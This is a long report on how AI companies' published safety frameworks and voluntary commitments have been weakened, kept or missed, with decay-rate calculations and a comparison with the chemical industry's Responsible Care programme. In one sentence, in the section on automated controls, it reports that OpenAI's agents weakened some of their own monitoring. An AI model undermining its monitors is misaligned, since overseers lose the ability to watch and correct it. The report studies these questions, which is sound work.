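| xAI, June 2026 | "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" | Each risk must be acceptable, with "a margin of security" | Nothing |

OpenAI's change is the clearest loss, because it reduced a promise of continued access for outside researchers and governments to a possibility. OpenAI introduced the revision as bringing "stronger requirements", and in some respects it may have, but Zhu counts 30 weakened commitments and two strengthened ones. Another unannounced change was a footnote stating that a model derived from one below the High threshold, for example by fine-tuning, would not ordinarily need additional safety measures.

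Google DeepMind's edit removed the "2x" figure, which an outsider could have used to argue that the company had reached its own threshold. The figure was arguably only an example, and under Zhu's rules the loss of an example is not normally material. But the company also removed the baseline years and narrowed the threshold from a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development to one that "has been used" that way, so a company following the new text can wait until the acceleration has happened.

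Meta's change is probably the least alarming, although it sounds the most alarming. Under the old framework, Meta already had to reduce a high-risk model's danger to a moderate level, which suggests that it could release the model once it had done so. The new framework forbids release unless Meta has strong additional evidence that its safeguards will withstand deliberate attacks. Zhu coded the change as both stronger and weaker, which counts as weaker under the coding rules.

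The MASK test measures how often a model lies. xAI's old limit was lenient, allowing a model to lie almost half the time, but anyone could run the test and compare the result with the limit. The new text requires someone at xAI to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and an outsider has no way to show that they decided wrongly.

### Other people who watch the texts

Stelling and colleagues had raised the problem before Zhu measured it. They graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. A company that adopted the industry's best practice on each criterion would have scored 54%.

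Google DeepMind and xAI revised their frameworks while the grading was under way, and both lost points. xAI dropped its promise that outside experts would test its safeguards, and changed a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances to "we may notify". Google DeepMind had committed that its safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough, "will be updated", but changed this to "may be updated if deemed necessary". It also replaced the names of three councils that oversaw decisions with "appropriate governance function".

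Stelling and colleagues concluded that some commitments had weakened without clear justification. Zhu's broader count supports this conclusion for Google DeepMind, where 17 commitments weakened and 7 strengthened. The result is more mixed for xAI, whose revision weakened 17 commitments, strengthened 10 and added 7.

Stelling and colleagues present version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework as evidence that companies can revise their frameworks more openly, because Anthropic published extensive reasons for giving up its pause promise. Zhu uses the same revision to show how much an account can leave out. Both readings are right, for different purposes. Readers need the reasons to decide whether Anthropic was justified, but an auditor who checks next year whether the company kept its promises will need a list of what those promises used to be, which Anthropic's 14,000 words of reasons did not provide.

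The Midas Project's Watchtower monitors AI companies' policy documents more continuously. It logs apparent violations and edits to the documents, including edits the companies did not announce. The log can alert people within days, while an academic study takes months. It can't show what share of changes goes unannounced, because that requires counting the announced ones too. Monitoring makes an unannounced edit more embarrassing, but as Gallagher points out in the group's newsletter, there is "no barrier to weakening commitments when they become inconvenient".

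### How far to trust the count

Zhu is the only person who coded the changes. A Claude model produced the first set of codes. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the other 466 after checking a sample of 45 and changing one. Because Zhu also wrote the rules and formed the hypothesis, an independent human coder would have been a valuable check.

Zhu had the model repeat the coding three times. The new codes often differed from the earlier ones on what counted as partly announced. Zhu re-examined the 249 disputed entries, had fresh copies of the model code them again without seeing the previous answers, and settled the remaining differences. Most of the resulting changes to the codes favoured the companies. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%.

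The 64% figure is therefore more reliable than the 30% figure, which depends heavily on how specific a vague sentence must be to count as pointing to a change. Careful readers can disagree about that.

Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty entries. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Both models scored 0.92 on whether a commitment had become weaker or stronger, but 0.59 and 0.60 on how well the company had announced the change. Those two scores are below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Models from one company may also share blind spots, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement between people with different views.

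Claude was also judging promises made by Anthropic, which built it. It doesn't seem to have been lenient, since the share of revisions counted as weakenings falls from 75% to 67% when Anthropic's are left out.

Some of Zhu's classifications are debatable. Zhu treats the original pause promise as silently weakened in version 2.0, because the closest passage there is a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". But version 2.0 kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so a reader could fairly call this a change of method rather than a weakening.

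The count also gives every commitment the same weight, so dropping a promise to pause training adds as much to the total as dropping a promise to hold a meeting. A company that made many specific promises also has more to weaken than one that made a few vague ones, which may partly explain why Anthropic's totals are so high. Nobody has made a similar count for safety rules in other industries, so it is hard to say whether 64% is unusually bad.

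These are changes to published texts. Stelling and colleagues note that a company might improve its internal practice while simplifying what it publishes, or the reverse. OpenAI may still give governments as much access as before, and Anthropic may still commission the security audits it used to describe in detail. But the studies show that outsiders have lost the promises they would need to cite in a complaint if the access or the audits stopped.

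### When a weaker promise is a better one

The first frameworks covered dangers nobody had managed before, so some of their rules were probably flawed. Anthropic's original policy required tests every three months. The company later found that this schedule led its teams to run tests often instead of improving them, so it lengthened the interval to six months. The policy also required a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in effective compute, which Anthropic dropped because the science of testing could not yet support such a precise figure.

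Both reasons are convincing. But Anthropic had fallen slightly short of both rules before it changed them, so a sceptic could say the company lowered the requirements to what it could manage. Both explanations could be true, since people often discover that a rule is badly designed when they fail to follow it.

In 2026, Naver, the South Korean internet company, replaced a similar rule with criteria based on a system's context, use and impact. Under the old rule, it aimed to test its systems every quarter, or sooner if their performance increased sixfold, which is hard to define for a language model. The new criteria may well direct attention to the systems that need it most, but a breach of them would be much harder for an outsider to recognize than a missed quarterly test.

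A framework can also become more thoughtful and less binding in the same revision. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an independent commentary on the April 2025 version, praises its clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together and its serious treatment of the danger of misaligned models inside the company. But the commentary also finds that the sections on safeguards do not specify how much assurance the safeguards must provide, so the document "isn't much of a commitment".

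Counting revisions cannot separate corrections from retreats, but some features of a revision help. A company is more believable when it says it is correcting a mistake if it announces the change, gives a reason that others can examine, and replaces the old rule with something that serves the same purpose. Google DeepMind, for example, could have replaced "2x" with a better number. It also matters whether the change comes just before a release that the old rule would have complicated.

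Anthropic's version 3.4 includes a weakening that does fairly well on these points. Until July 2026, the company shared its unredacted risk reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now shares them with at least 200 people, and other cleared staff receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic listed the change in its changelog and explained that some information was too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company. Fewer employees can now check the whole report against the public version, but they know about the change and can argue about it.

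## Promises kept, late, missed or impossible to check

Comparing two versions of a framework shows how a promise changed, but not whether the company kept it while it lasted. There are four possible outcomes:

- **Kept:** the company did what it promised on time, and outsiders can see evidence of this.
- **Kept late:** the company did it after the date it had given.
- **Missed:** the date passed without the company doing it, or the company did something it had promised not to do.
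- **Not verifiable:** outsiders can't tell what the company did.

Whether a company's silence is evidence of a broken promise depends on what it promised. A company that promised to publish a safety report with every new model has broken that promise if no report appears. But a company that promised to restrict access to its model weights may be doing so thoroughly without telling anyone, though people often count such unverifiable promises as broken.

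### Sixteen companies and the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the most systematic check of the 2023 commitments, has this problem. It scored the fifteen companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. It divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company got a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had met it. Press reports and leaks did not count.

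Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 of them, about 76%, and the whole team discussed the rest. Many disagreements arose because the commitments were vague. For example, the companies had promised to work on "protecting children" without specifying what that required.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. The other ten ranged from IBM at 53% down to Apple at 13%, though Apple had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

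| Commitment | Average score | What affected the score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% | Half the companies made no such models and mostly got the points anyway |
| Publish reports on models | 64% | Every company described what its models could do |
| Study harms to society | 55% | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
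| Share information about risks | 53% | All sixteen got a point for belonging to a US government consortium |
| Red-team models | 35% | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every danger listed |
| Use AI on society's greatest problems | 35% | No company showed that it helped citizens understand the technology |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% | At least ten companies scored zero |

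Weight security has the worst average score in the paper, whichever of the paper's two figures is used. The average is 17% if Palantir is one of eleven companies with no points, as the text lists it, and 23% if it has all three points, as in the table of scores.

### What a zero means

Apart from the promise to publish reports, the White House commitments did not require companies to publish evidence of compliance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without saying so. Their scores therefore depend on both how many promises the companies kept and how many of those they documented in public.

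If the scoring is accurate, the average score is the share of promises that the companies both kept and published proof of keeping. On the lower count for weight security, they earned 8 of 48 possible points, or about 17%. They would get that score if they kept every promise and published proof for one in six, or if they kept only one in six and published proof for all of those. The share of promises they kept could therefore be anywhere from about 17% to 100%.

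A low score is still fair grounds for criticising a company's disclosure. Each of the three parts of the weight security promise had been documented by at least one company, so the others could probably have disclosed more without helping thieves. For example, only Anthropic (and Palantir, on the higher count) showed that it had a programme to detect insider threats, which the commitment explicitly required. A company can confirm that it has such a programme without explaining how it works.

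Scoring by disclosure can also overstate companies' performance. The average for labelling was 92%, but only 84% among the eight companies that made audio or image models. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, found that most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. Google, Microsoft and Meta paid outsiders to report flaws but excluded jailbreaks. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, said the commitments were worded so vaguely that such a programme arguably complied. He also said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk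 the commitments mention. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous hacking ability, a possible precursor to self-copying.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. Membership may encourage good practice, but the members are also the large model developers for whom the commitments made most sense. Some of the other signatories hardly develop models and would have few model weights to protect.

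These findings describe 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated the assessment with the same indicators. The closest later source is Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores how much developers disclose about their models. Among the six companies it scored in 2023, 2024 and 2025, Meta fell from first to fifth, OpenAI fell from second to sixth, and Anthropic rose from fifth to second. OpenAI's lead in the White House study may therefore be out of date, at least on disclosure.

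### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they included a promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Nine of the sixteen original signatories appear to have published one by then. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Naver published theirs in 2023 or 2024. Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon published in the last days before the summit, so the deadline evidently got some companies to act.

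xAI had only a draft. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR listed no framework from the other six: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. Those six missed the promise. Here a lack of public evidence is enough, because they had promised a public document.

The Midas Project (2025) was stricter when it graded the sixteen companies nine days after the deadline. It found that ten, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. It found every company's risk thresholds vague and incomplete. Its count of ten is higher than the number of missing frameworks because a company could publish a framework on time but omit something it had promised to include. Meta's framework, for instance, was on time, but the Midas Project did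 not think it was complete.

xAI's record is a mixture of late and missed. Gallagher describes its February draft as consisting largely of placeholders. xAI gave itself until 10 May to publish a final version and missed that date too, as Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*. xAI (2025) published a fuller framework on 20 August, 102 days after its own deadline and more than six months after the one agreed in Seoul. Even then, the framework described thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

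In the meantime, xAI had released a new leading model, Grok 4, without any safety reports (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*). This mattered more than the date on the framework, because a company is supposed to have a framework in place when it decides whether to release a model. But xAI had not signed the White House commitments, in which its rivals promised to report on new models, so it did not break that promise.

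### Safety reports that came after the model

Google kept that promise late. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model in March 2025 but did not publish a model card, a document describing a model and its safety tests, until about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying that the first release was experimental, but people could already use the model, so the label did little to reduce the need for a report.

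A similar dispute followed an update to Google's Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini models, in early 2026. Google said that its evaluations of the earlier model still applied and, when pressed, added that further tests had shown the update to be safe. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro, this time with a model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on this new model, which would mean that people used it for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The inference is reasonable, but Google may well have done the additional tests on time. The public had no way to check until the model card appeared.

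OpenAI's GPT-4.1 is harder to classify. OpenAI released it in April 2025 without a system card and told TechCrunch that the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. The White House promise covered models more powerful than any "currently released" model, including GPT-4. If "currently" refers to July 2023, when OpenAI signed, GPT-4.1 was probably covered, because it was better than the original GPT-4. If it refers to the time of each release, OpenAI did not have to publish a report, because it had already released more capable models. Both readings are plausible, so GPT-4.1 was not clearly a breach, though a short report would have taken OpenAI little effort.

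### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to controlling AI much smarter than humans. It set up a team for this under Ilya Sutskever, one of its founders, and Jan Leike. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sam Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said the company was committed to doing it, but he gave no figure for the computing power. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and that the team's share had never come close to 20%.

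Many people count this as a broken promise, and OpenAI clearly abandoned the original plan. But the four years don't end until July 2027, and OpenAI did not promise all the computing power to one team, so it could argue that safety research elsewhere in the company counts. The amount is also much smaller than it sounds, because OpenAI promised a share of the computing power it had in 2023. If its computing power has grown twentyfold since (an invented figure), the whole pledge would equal 1% of what it has now.

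The available evidence strongly suggests that OpenAI was far behind in the first year. Outsiders cannot verify whether it has caught up, because OpenAI has published no running total. OpenAI could easily have avoided this by promising an annual figure and defining which research counts.

### The July 2026 review

On 7 July 2026, WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026), a story for the public radio programme *Here & Now*, reported that a third-party review had found leading companies quietly backing away from some safety protocols. The review was the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

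The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents, news reports, test results and a 35-question survey. Five companies answered the survey: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the six areas, on a scale where a C is 2.0 and an A is 4.0.

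| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

"Existential safety" means how well a company has prepared for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Since the previous edition in December 2025, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C, but this means very little because it missed a C+ by only 0.02 points and the institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators.

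These grades measure how good a company's safety practices are, not whether it keeps its promises. DeepSeek got an F, but it did not sign the Seoul commitments in May 2024, so it could not have broken them. A company that kept most of its promises could get a better grade than one that kept all of them, if it had promised much more.

The review concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models approached certain danger levels. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering, told Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, that Google DeepMind and Meta had "voided those commitments entirely". That seems too strong for Meta, whose new framework still forbids the release of a high-risk model without strong evidence that its safeguards will hold. The finding about Anthropic is easier to support,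 because the company announced that it was giving up its general pause promise. Meta and Anthropic each changed a promise before having to act on it, rather than missing it.

Future of Life Institute staff could not verify what companies told them and had to assume that official reports were true. They didn't grade the security of model weights because companies rarely disclose enough about it. Leaving it ungraded is better than giving it a zero, provided readers remember that the grade leaves out one of the most important safeguards.

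Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. One reviewer, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, the advocacy group whose lawyer disputed OpenAI's reading of its own framework in February. The panel's views probably affected how harsh the grades were, but they don't explain the changes that anyone can find by comparing the companies' documents.

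Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their weights, whose customers can then add the safety controls they need. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is a risk. Its objection is fair for some of the indicators. But Mistral could have released weights and still published the safety framework it promised in Seoul, and in July 2026 the institute was still recommending that it publish one.

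### Anthropic's roadmap as a record

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is the best public record of a company meeting and changing its own goals. The company introduced the roadmap in February 2026 with target dates, and its *Previous goals* (2026) preserves the original wording of past goals.

| Goal | Target date | What Anthropic reports |
|---|---|---|
| Write an internal report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished on 29 March |
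| Choose and start one to three ambitious security projects | 1 April 2026 | Had started two by 2 April |
| Test working under extreme security (first phase) | 15 May 2026, later 30 September | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Publish proposals for regulating AI | 1 July 2026 | Considered it met as of 8 July |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Did much of it, then retired the goal on 19 October |
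| Find jailbreaks better than outside bug hunters | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 |

This is a good record overall. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of solving the jailbreak problem, but it finished that work almost three months early. It met the data goal on time, and its policy proposals were at most about a week late. It announced the one postponement before the original date.

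Anthropic missed part of its Constitution goal. It had planned to thoroughly test its arguments that Claude was well aligned, partly by building deliberately misaligned models to see whether its methods would catch them. In October, it publicly acknowledged that it had done less of this testing than intended. It then retired the whole goal, eighteen days after the target date, while it reconsidered which alignment goals would be most useful. Anthropic says it will try not to make its goals less ambitious simply because it can't carry them out, but its explanation for retiring this one doesn't make clear whether that happened here.

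Anthropic had already loosened another part of the same goal. It originally planned to update the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. In July, it changed the deadline to 90 days after it deploys a model trained on the new version. Training takes time, so the public may now wait longer. Anthropic called the change a clarification, but it preserved the old wording, so anyone can see the difference.

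Some of the goals are hard to fail. After the data report, Anthropic promised to publish a new goal or announce that it wasn't setting one, and in May it announced that it wasn't. One of its current goals, due on 15 January 2027, is to publish a proposal on the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to. Anthropic can keep these promises by making an announcement, which has some value, without doing the work a reader might expect from the goal's title.

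Anthropic also grades itself. Its policy proposals are public, but the data report is internal, and in October the company was still planning to publish a fuller account of the jailbreak work. Treating those goals as kept means taking Anthropic's word for it, which is inconsistent with counting another company's undocumented security work as a failure, so "reported as kept" is a more accurate label.

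Other companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce, have published accounts of what they did about the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues disagreed with some of these. For example, Meta counted its public documents as sharing information with other companies and governments, and Salesforce counted a bug bounty without specifying that it covered AI. The researchers preferred a page where Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each.

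Anthropic appears to be the only large developer that keeps a dated list of safety goals with an archive of the ones it changed. Comparisons of missed goals can easily be unfair to Anthropic, because its postponed and abandoned goals are public, while a rival could drop an internal goal without leaving a public record.

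## Whether commitments held by norms decay faster

The decay rate is the number of commitments a company has weakened or dropped, divided by the total time its commitments have been in force, measured in commitment-years. For example, ten commitments that each last six months add up to five commitment-years. A count of broken commitments alone doesn't show how quickly they weaken, because some have been in force for years and others for only a few weeks.

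### Calculating a decay rate

Zhu's counts and version dates are enough to calculate this rate for published frameworks. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework contained 41 commitments and lasted 484 days (about 1.325 years), for a total of about 54.3 commitment-years. The April 2025 revision weakened or removed 30 of the 41, a decay rate of 30 ÷ 54.3, or about 0.55 per commitment-year.

Google DeepMind's version 3.0 contained 39 commitments and lasted 207 days (about 0.567 years), which makes 22.1 commitment-years. Version 3.1 weakened six of them, a rate of about 0.27 per commitment-year, which is half of OpenAI's rate.

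The same calculation for all twelve revisions that Zhu traced gives these results:

| Revision | Commitments in the older text | Years in force | Commitment-years | Weakened, removed or moved | Decay rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 73 | 1.07 | 78.3 | 47 | 0.60 |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 69 | 0.78 | 54.0 | 56 | 1.04 |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 33 | 0.63 | 20.8 | 17 | 0.82 |
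| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 39 | 0.57 | 22.1 | 6 | 0.27 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 49 | 1.17 | 57.4 | 11 | 0.19 |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 40 | 0.98 | 39.2 | 9 | 0.23 |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 17 | 2.05 | 34.9 | 11 | 0.32 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 41 | 1.33 | 54.3 | 30 | 0.55 |
| xAI, four revisions together | 42 to 48 | 1.38 | 61.4 | 43 | 0.70 |

The overall rate is about 0.54. Zhu counts commitments that moved to another document along with those that weakened, but only eight moved, so including them makes little difference.

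The choice of starting date matters more. Anthropic's rate of 1.04 is based on only the nine months that version 2.2 was in force. Most of that version's commitments probably dated from version 2.0, seven months earlier, and counting from then would lower the rate to about 0.60. Rates over such short periods can also vary widely, as Google DeepMind's did between its two revisions.

Every period in the table ends with a revision, which makes the rates too high. The table leaves out the time since each company's latest revision and five developers that had published only one version. OpenAI's current framework had been in force for about 1.64 years by early December 2026. If it contains 45 commitments (a guess), including that time adds about 74 commitment-years without any weakening and lowers OpenAI's rate from 0.55 to about 0.23. A company could also keep its rate at zero by never revising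 a bad framework.

### Why these rates can't compare kinds of hold

Each of these rates combines every kind of commitment. Testing whether commitments held by norms decay faster would require a separate rate for each kind: those held by norms, enforced by systems, checked externally, and backed by law.

Zhu sorts commitments by subject and counts 86 material changes to governance commitments and 34 to security commitments across the twelve revisions. These totals don't show that commitments held by norms decay faster, even if governance is treated as a matter of norms and security as a matter of technology. They include new commitments, and Zhu doesn't report how many commitments on each subject were in force. Governance may have more changes because frameworks contain more commitments on it.

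Companies also left 78% of the governance changes at least partly unannounced, compared with 55% of the security changes. The margins of error overlap, and Zhu draws no conclusion from differences between subjects.

Commitments on the same subject can be kept in force by different things. A lock that requires two people's approval and a plan to hire security auditors are both security commitments, but software enforces only the lock. Zhu has published the full coding sheet with the wording of each commitment, so another researcher could add the missing classification by what keeps each one in force.

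Even then, the result would describe companies' documents rather than their practice, a limit that Stelling and colleagues also point out. If a company quietly stopped running a test without editing its framework, its measured decay rate would stay the same.

### Signs that discretionary promises go first

In less than twelve months, four leading developers loosened their rules on holding back a model. OpenAI added its competitor clause in April 2025. In September, Google DeepMind revised its framework to let release decisions consider how much danger a model would add beyond that already posed by competitors' models. Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause in February 2026. In April, Meta replaced its "do not release" rule with a conditional one, though parts of the new rule are stricter.

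Meanwhile, automated controls mostly expanded. Anthropic's misuse filters became cheaper to run and harder to bypass, and OpenAI made its new monitoring of training mandatory for its most capable models.

Comparing safeguards on the same subject within one company is more informative, because it removes differences between companies. Anthropic narrowed its written standard for securing model weights in May 2025, but a year later it was tightening access to the systems that hold the weights. In May 2026 it raised the threshold at which a model would need stronger safeguards against new biological weapons, although its filters had improved since the year before. In both cases, the part that depended on a decision got weaker while the automated part got stronger.

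Two cases from one company are a small sample, and most of what the public knows about the tighter access comes from Anthropic. Another plausible explanation is that delaying a model costs far more than running a filter. If companies loosen whatever is most expensive to keep, cheap norms should outlast expensive controls.

Anthropic's redlines slightly support the first half of that prediction. Publishing a redline costs almost nothing and no law requires it, and Anthropic has done so for five of its seven revisions. OpenAI's monitoring could test the second half. It is automated but adds about 20% to computing costs, and it has been running only since the summer of 2026. If OpenAI cuts it back while demand for computing is high, that would suggest cost matters more than automation.

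### Signs that norms can last

Anthropic's six-week delay and OpenAI's two-week pause in training both went beyond what the companies' published rules clearly required. A decay rate reflects the loss of Anthropic's pause clause but cannot reflect either company's restraint.

Commitments that rest on norms can also get stronger. Google DeepMind strengthened much of its norm-based text in version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework. Anthropic's promise to work towards outside review was largely a statement of intent in February 2026, but by October METR had six people inside the company.

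Automated controls fail too, in ways that a count of revisions would miss. Anthropic's biological filters were off for contractors' conversations for eleven months. They had never run on that traffic, so the commitment had not decayed, but someone who classified it as system-enforced would have recorded it as kept throughout that time. OpenAI's agents weakened some of their own monitoring without any change to the company's framework.

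Anthropic's narrower security standard also counts against a simple version of the claim, in which promises about technical subjects are safe from weakening.

### Where the comparison can go wrong

Companies tend to automate the promises they already want to keep. A developer has strong commercial reasons to protect its weights whether or not it has promised to, because a thief could use them to compete with it. It has no similar reason to automate a pause in its own training. If weight security lasts longer than the pause promise, the company's interests alone might explain the difference.

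Ignoring when technical enforcement began can also make it look more effective than it is. Suppose a company promises to test every model, keeps the promise by hand for two years, and then builds software that blocks a release until the test results are in. A researcher who records this as a system-enforced promise that has lasted three years wrongly credits the software with the two years when people did the work. Promises that the company dropped in those first two years never had the chance to become system-enforced. Statisticians call this immortal time bias, and the remedy is to classify each year by the mechanism that upheld the promise at the time.

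Changes to text are also much easier to see than changes to settings. Suppose both kinds of commitment weaken at a rate of 0.30 a year, and outsiders detect 90% of weakened texts but only 20% of weakened settings. They would calculate rates of 0.27 and 0.06, so norm-held commitments would seem to decay more than four times as fast when the true rates were equal. These percentages are invented, but the direction of the error is fairly certain. Anyone with an old copy can find an edited sentence, while Anthropic took eleven months to notice that its own filters were missing.

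Older commitments are also more likely to have been weakened because companies have had more time to weaken them. If a commitment faces a constant risk of 0.30 a year, the chance that a company has weakened it after *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.3*t*). That is 64% for a promise from July 2023 and 10% for one from August 2026. The White House commitments are therefore likely to look worse than OpenAI's new monitoring even if both are equally durable.

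Dividing by commitment-years corrects for this only if a promise's risk of decay stays constant over its life, and it may not. The earliest frameworks contained untested rules that companies might have needed to correct soon after writing them. The pressure to abandon a promise also changes from year to year. A promise about dangerous models was easy to keep in 2023, when no model came near the threshold.

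### What a fair test would need

A fair test would classify commitments before anyone looked at what happened to them. Someone who already knows that Anthropic dropped its pause clause might be too quick to classify it as held only by norms. At least two people should classify the commitments independently, and they should treat the parts of each promise separately, since a lock on model weights may last longer than the standard it has to meet, or the reverse.

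The test would need to include commitments that are still in force, and to record when each commitment began, when what held it in place changed, and when the company weakened it. It would also need to measure whether companies kept their commitments in practice. For example, an evaluator inside a company could check every month whether the two-person rule was switched on and whether staff had run the promised tests. The evaluator should check both kinds of commitment equally often, or the visibility problem would return.

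The hardest requirement to meet is that the commitments burden the company about equally. One approach is to compare pairs that do, such as two safety checks that each delay a release by a day. Software blocks the release until staff complete the first check, while only a written instruction requires the second. If staff skip the second check more often after a year, the burden is unlikely to explain the difference. A company could even choose at random which checks to automate, as the researchers in Gujarat randomly assigned auditors to factories.

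The test would also need enough cases. If norm-held commitments weakened twice as fast, a study with equal numbers of both kinds would have to observe about 65 weakenings for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, using the standard formula 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (ln 2)². The formula requires each weakening to be independent, and Zhu's 230 probably are not all independent. OpenAI's 30 came in one document on one day, presumably from the same group of people. The twelve revisions that Zhu traced, from seven companies, may be closer to the real sample size.

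Nobody appears to have published a study of whether commitments held by norms decay faster than those enforced by infrastructure. Zhu measures changes without classifying what holds each commitment in place, and the study of the White House commitments scored compliance on a single date. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares six ways of governing AI, ranging from court oversight of sentencing software to AI companies' voluntary commitments, but it doesn't measure decay, and its conclusions rest on one person's ratings.

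Rost's comparison also can't separate the effects of weak institutions from the difficulty of overseeing very capable AI, because the voluntary commitments have the weakest institutions in the sample and govern some of the most capable systems. A study of decay would have the same problem. Older industries provide better evidence, because researchers have had decades of outcomes to measure.

### The chemical industry's promise

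In October 1989, the US chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of environmental and safety codes. Public trust in the industry had fallen sharply, partly because a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Every member of the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

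The programme was much like the first AI safety frameworks. Its pollution code required companies to keep reducing waste but didn't specify by how much. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the result. No outsider had to check the grades. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

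In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether this worked by following 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996, all of which were required by law to report their toxic emissions. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, estimated what a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and measured how far each facility was above or below that level.

Companies in Responsible Care were dirtier than others in their sectors when it began, and they improved more slowly than non-members. But the effect of membership was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. That estimate depends on the relatively few companies that joined or left during the period, so it may have missed a real effect. The study is decent evidence that the programme didn't speed up members' progress, but much weaker evidence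 that it slowed them down.

Responsible Care's members were improving no faster than they had before the program. But the industry's total toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, so someone who looked only at that total could easily have credited the program.

Companies chose whether to join, so members are hard to compare with non-members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger explain in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that a company might join because it is struggling with pollution and wants help, or because it is already cleaning up and wants credit. The first motive would make the programme look worse than it is, and the second would make it look better.

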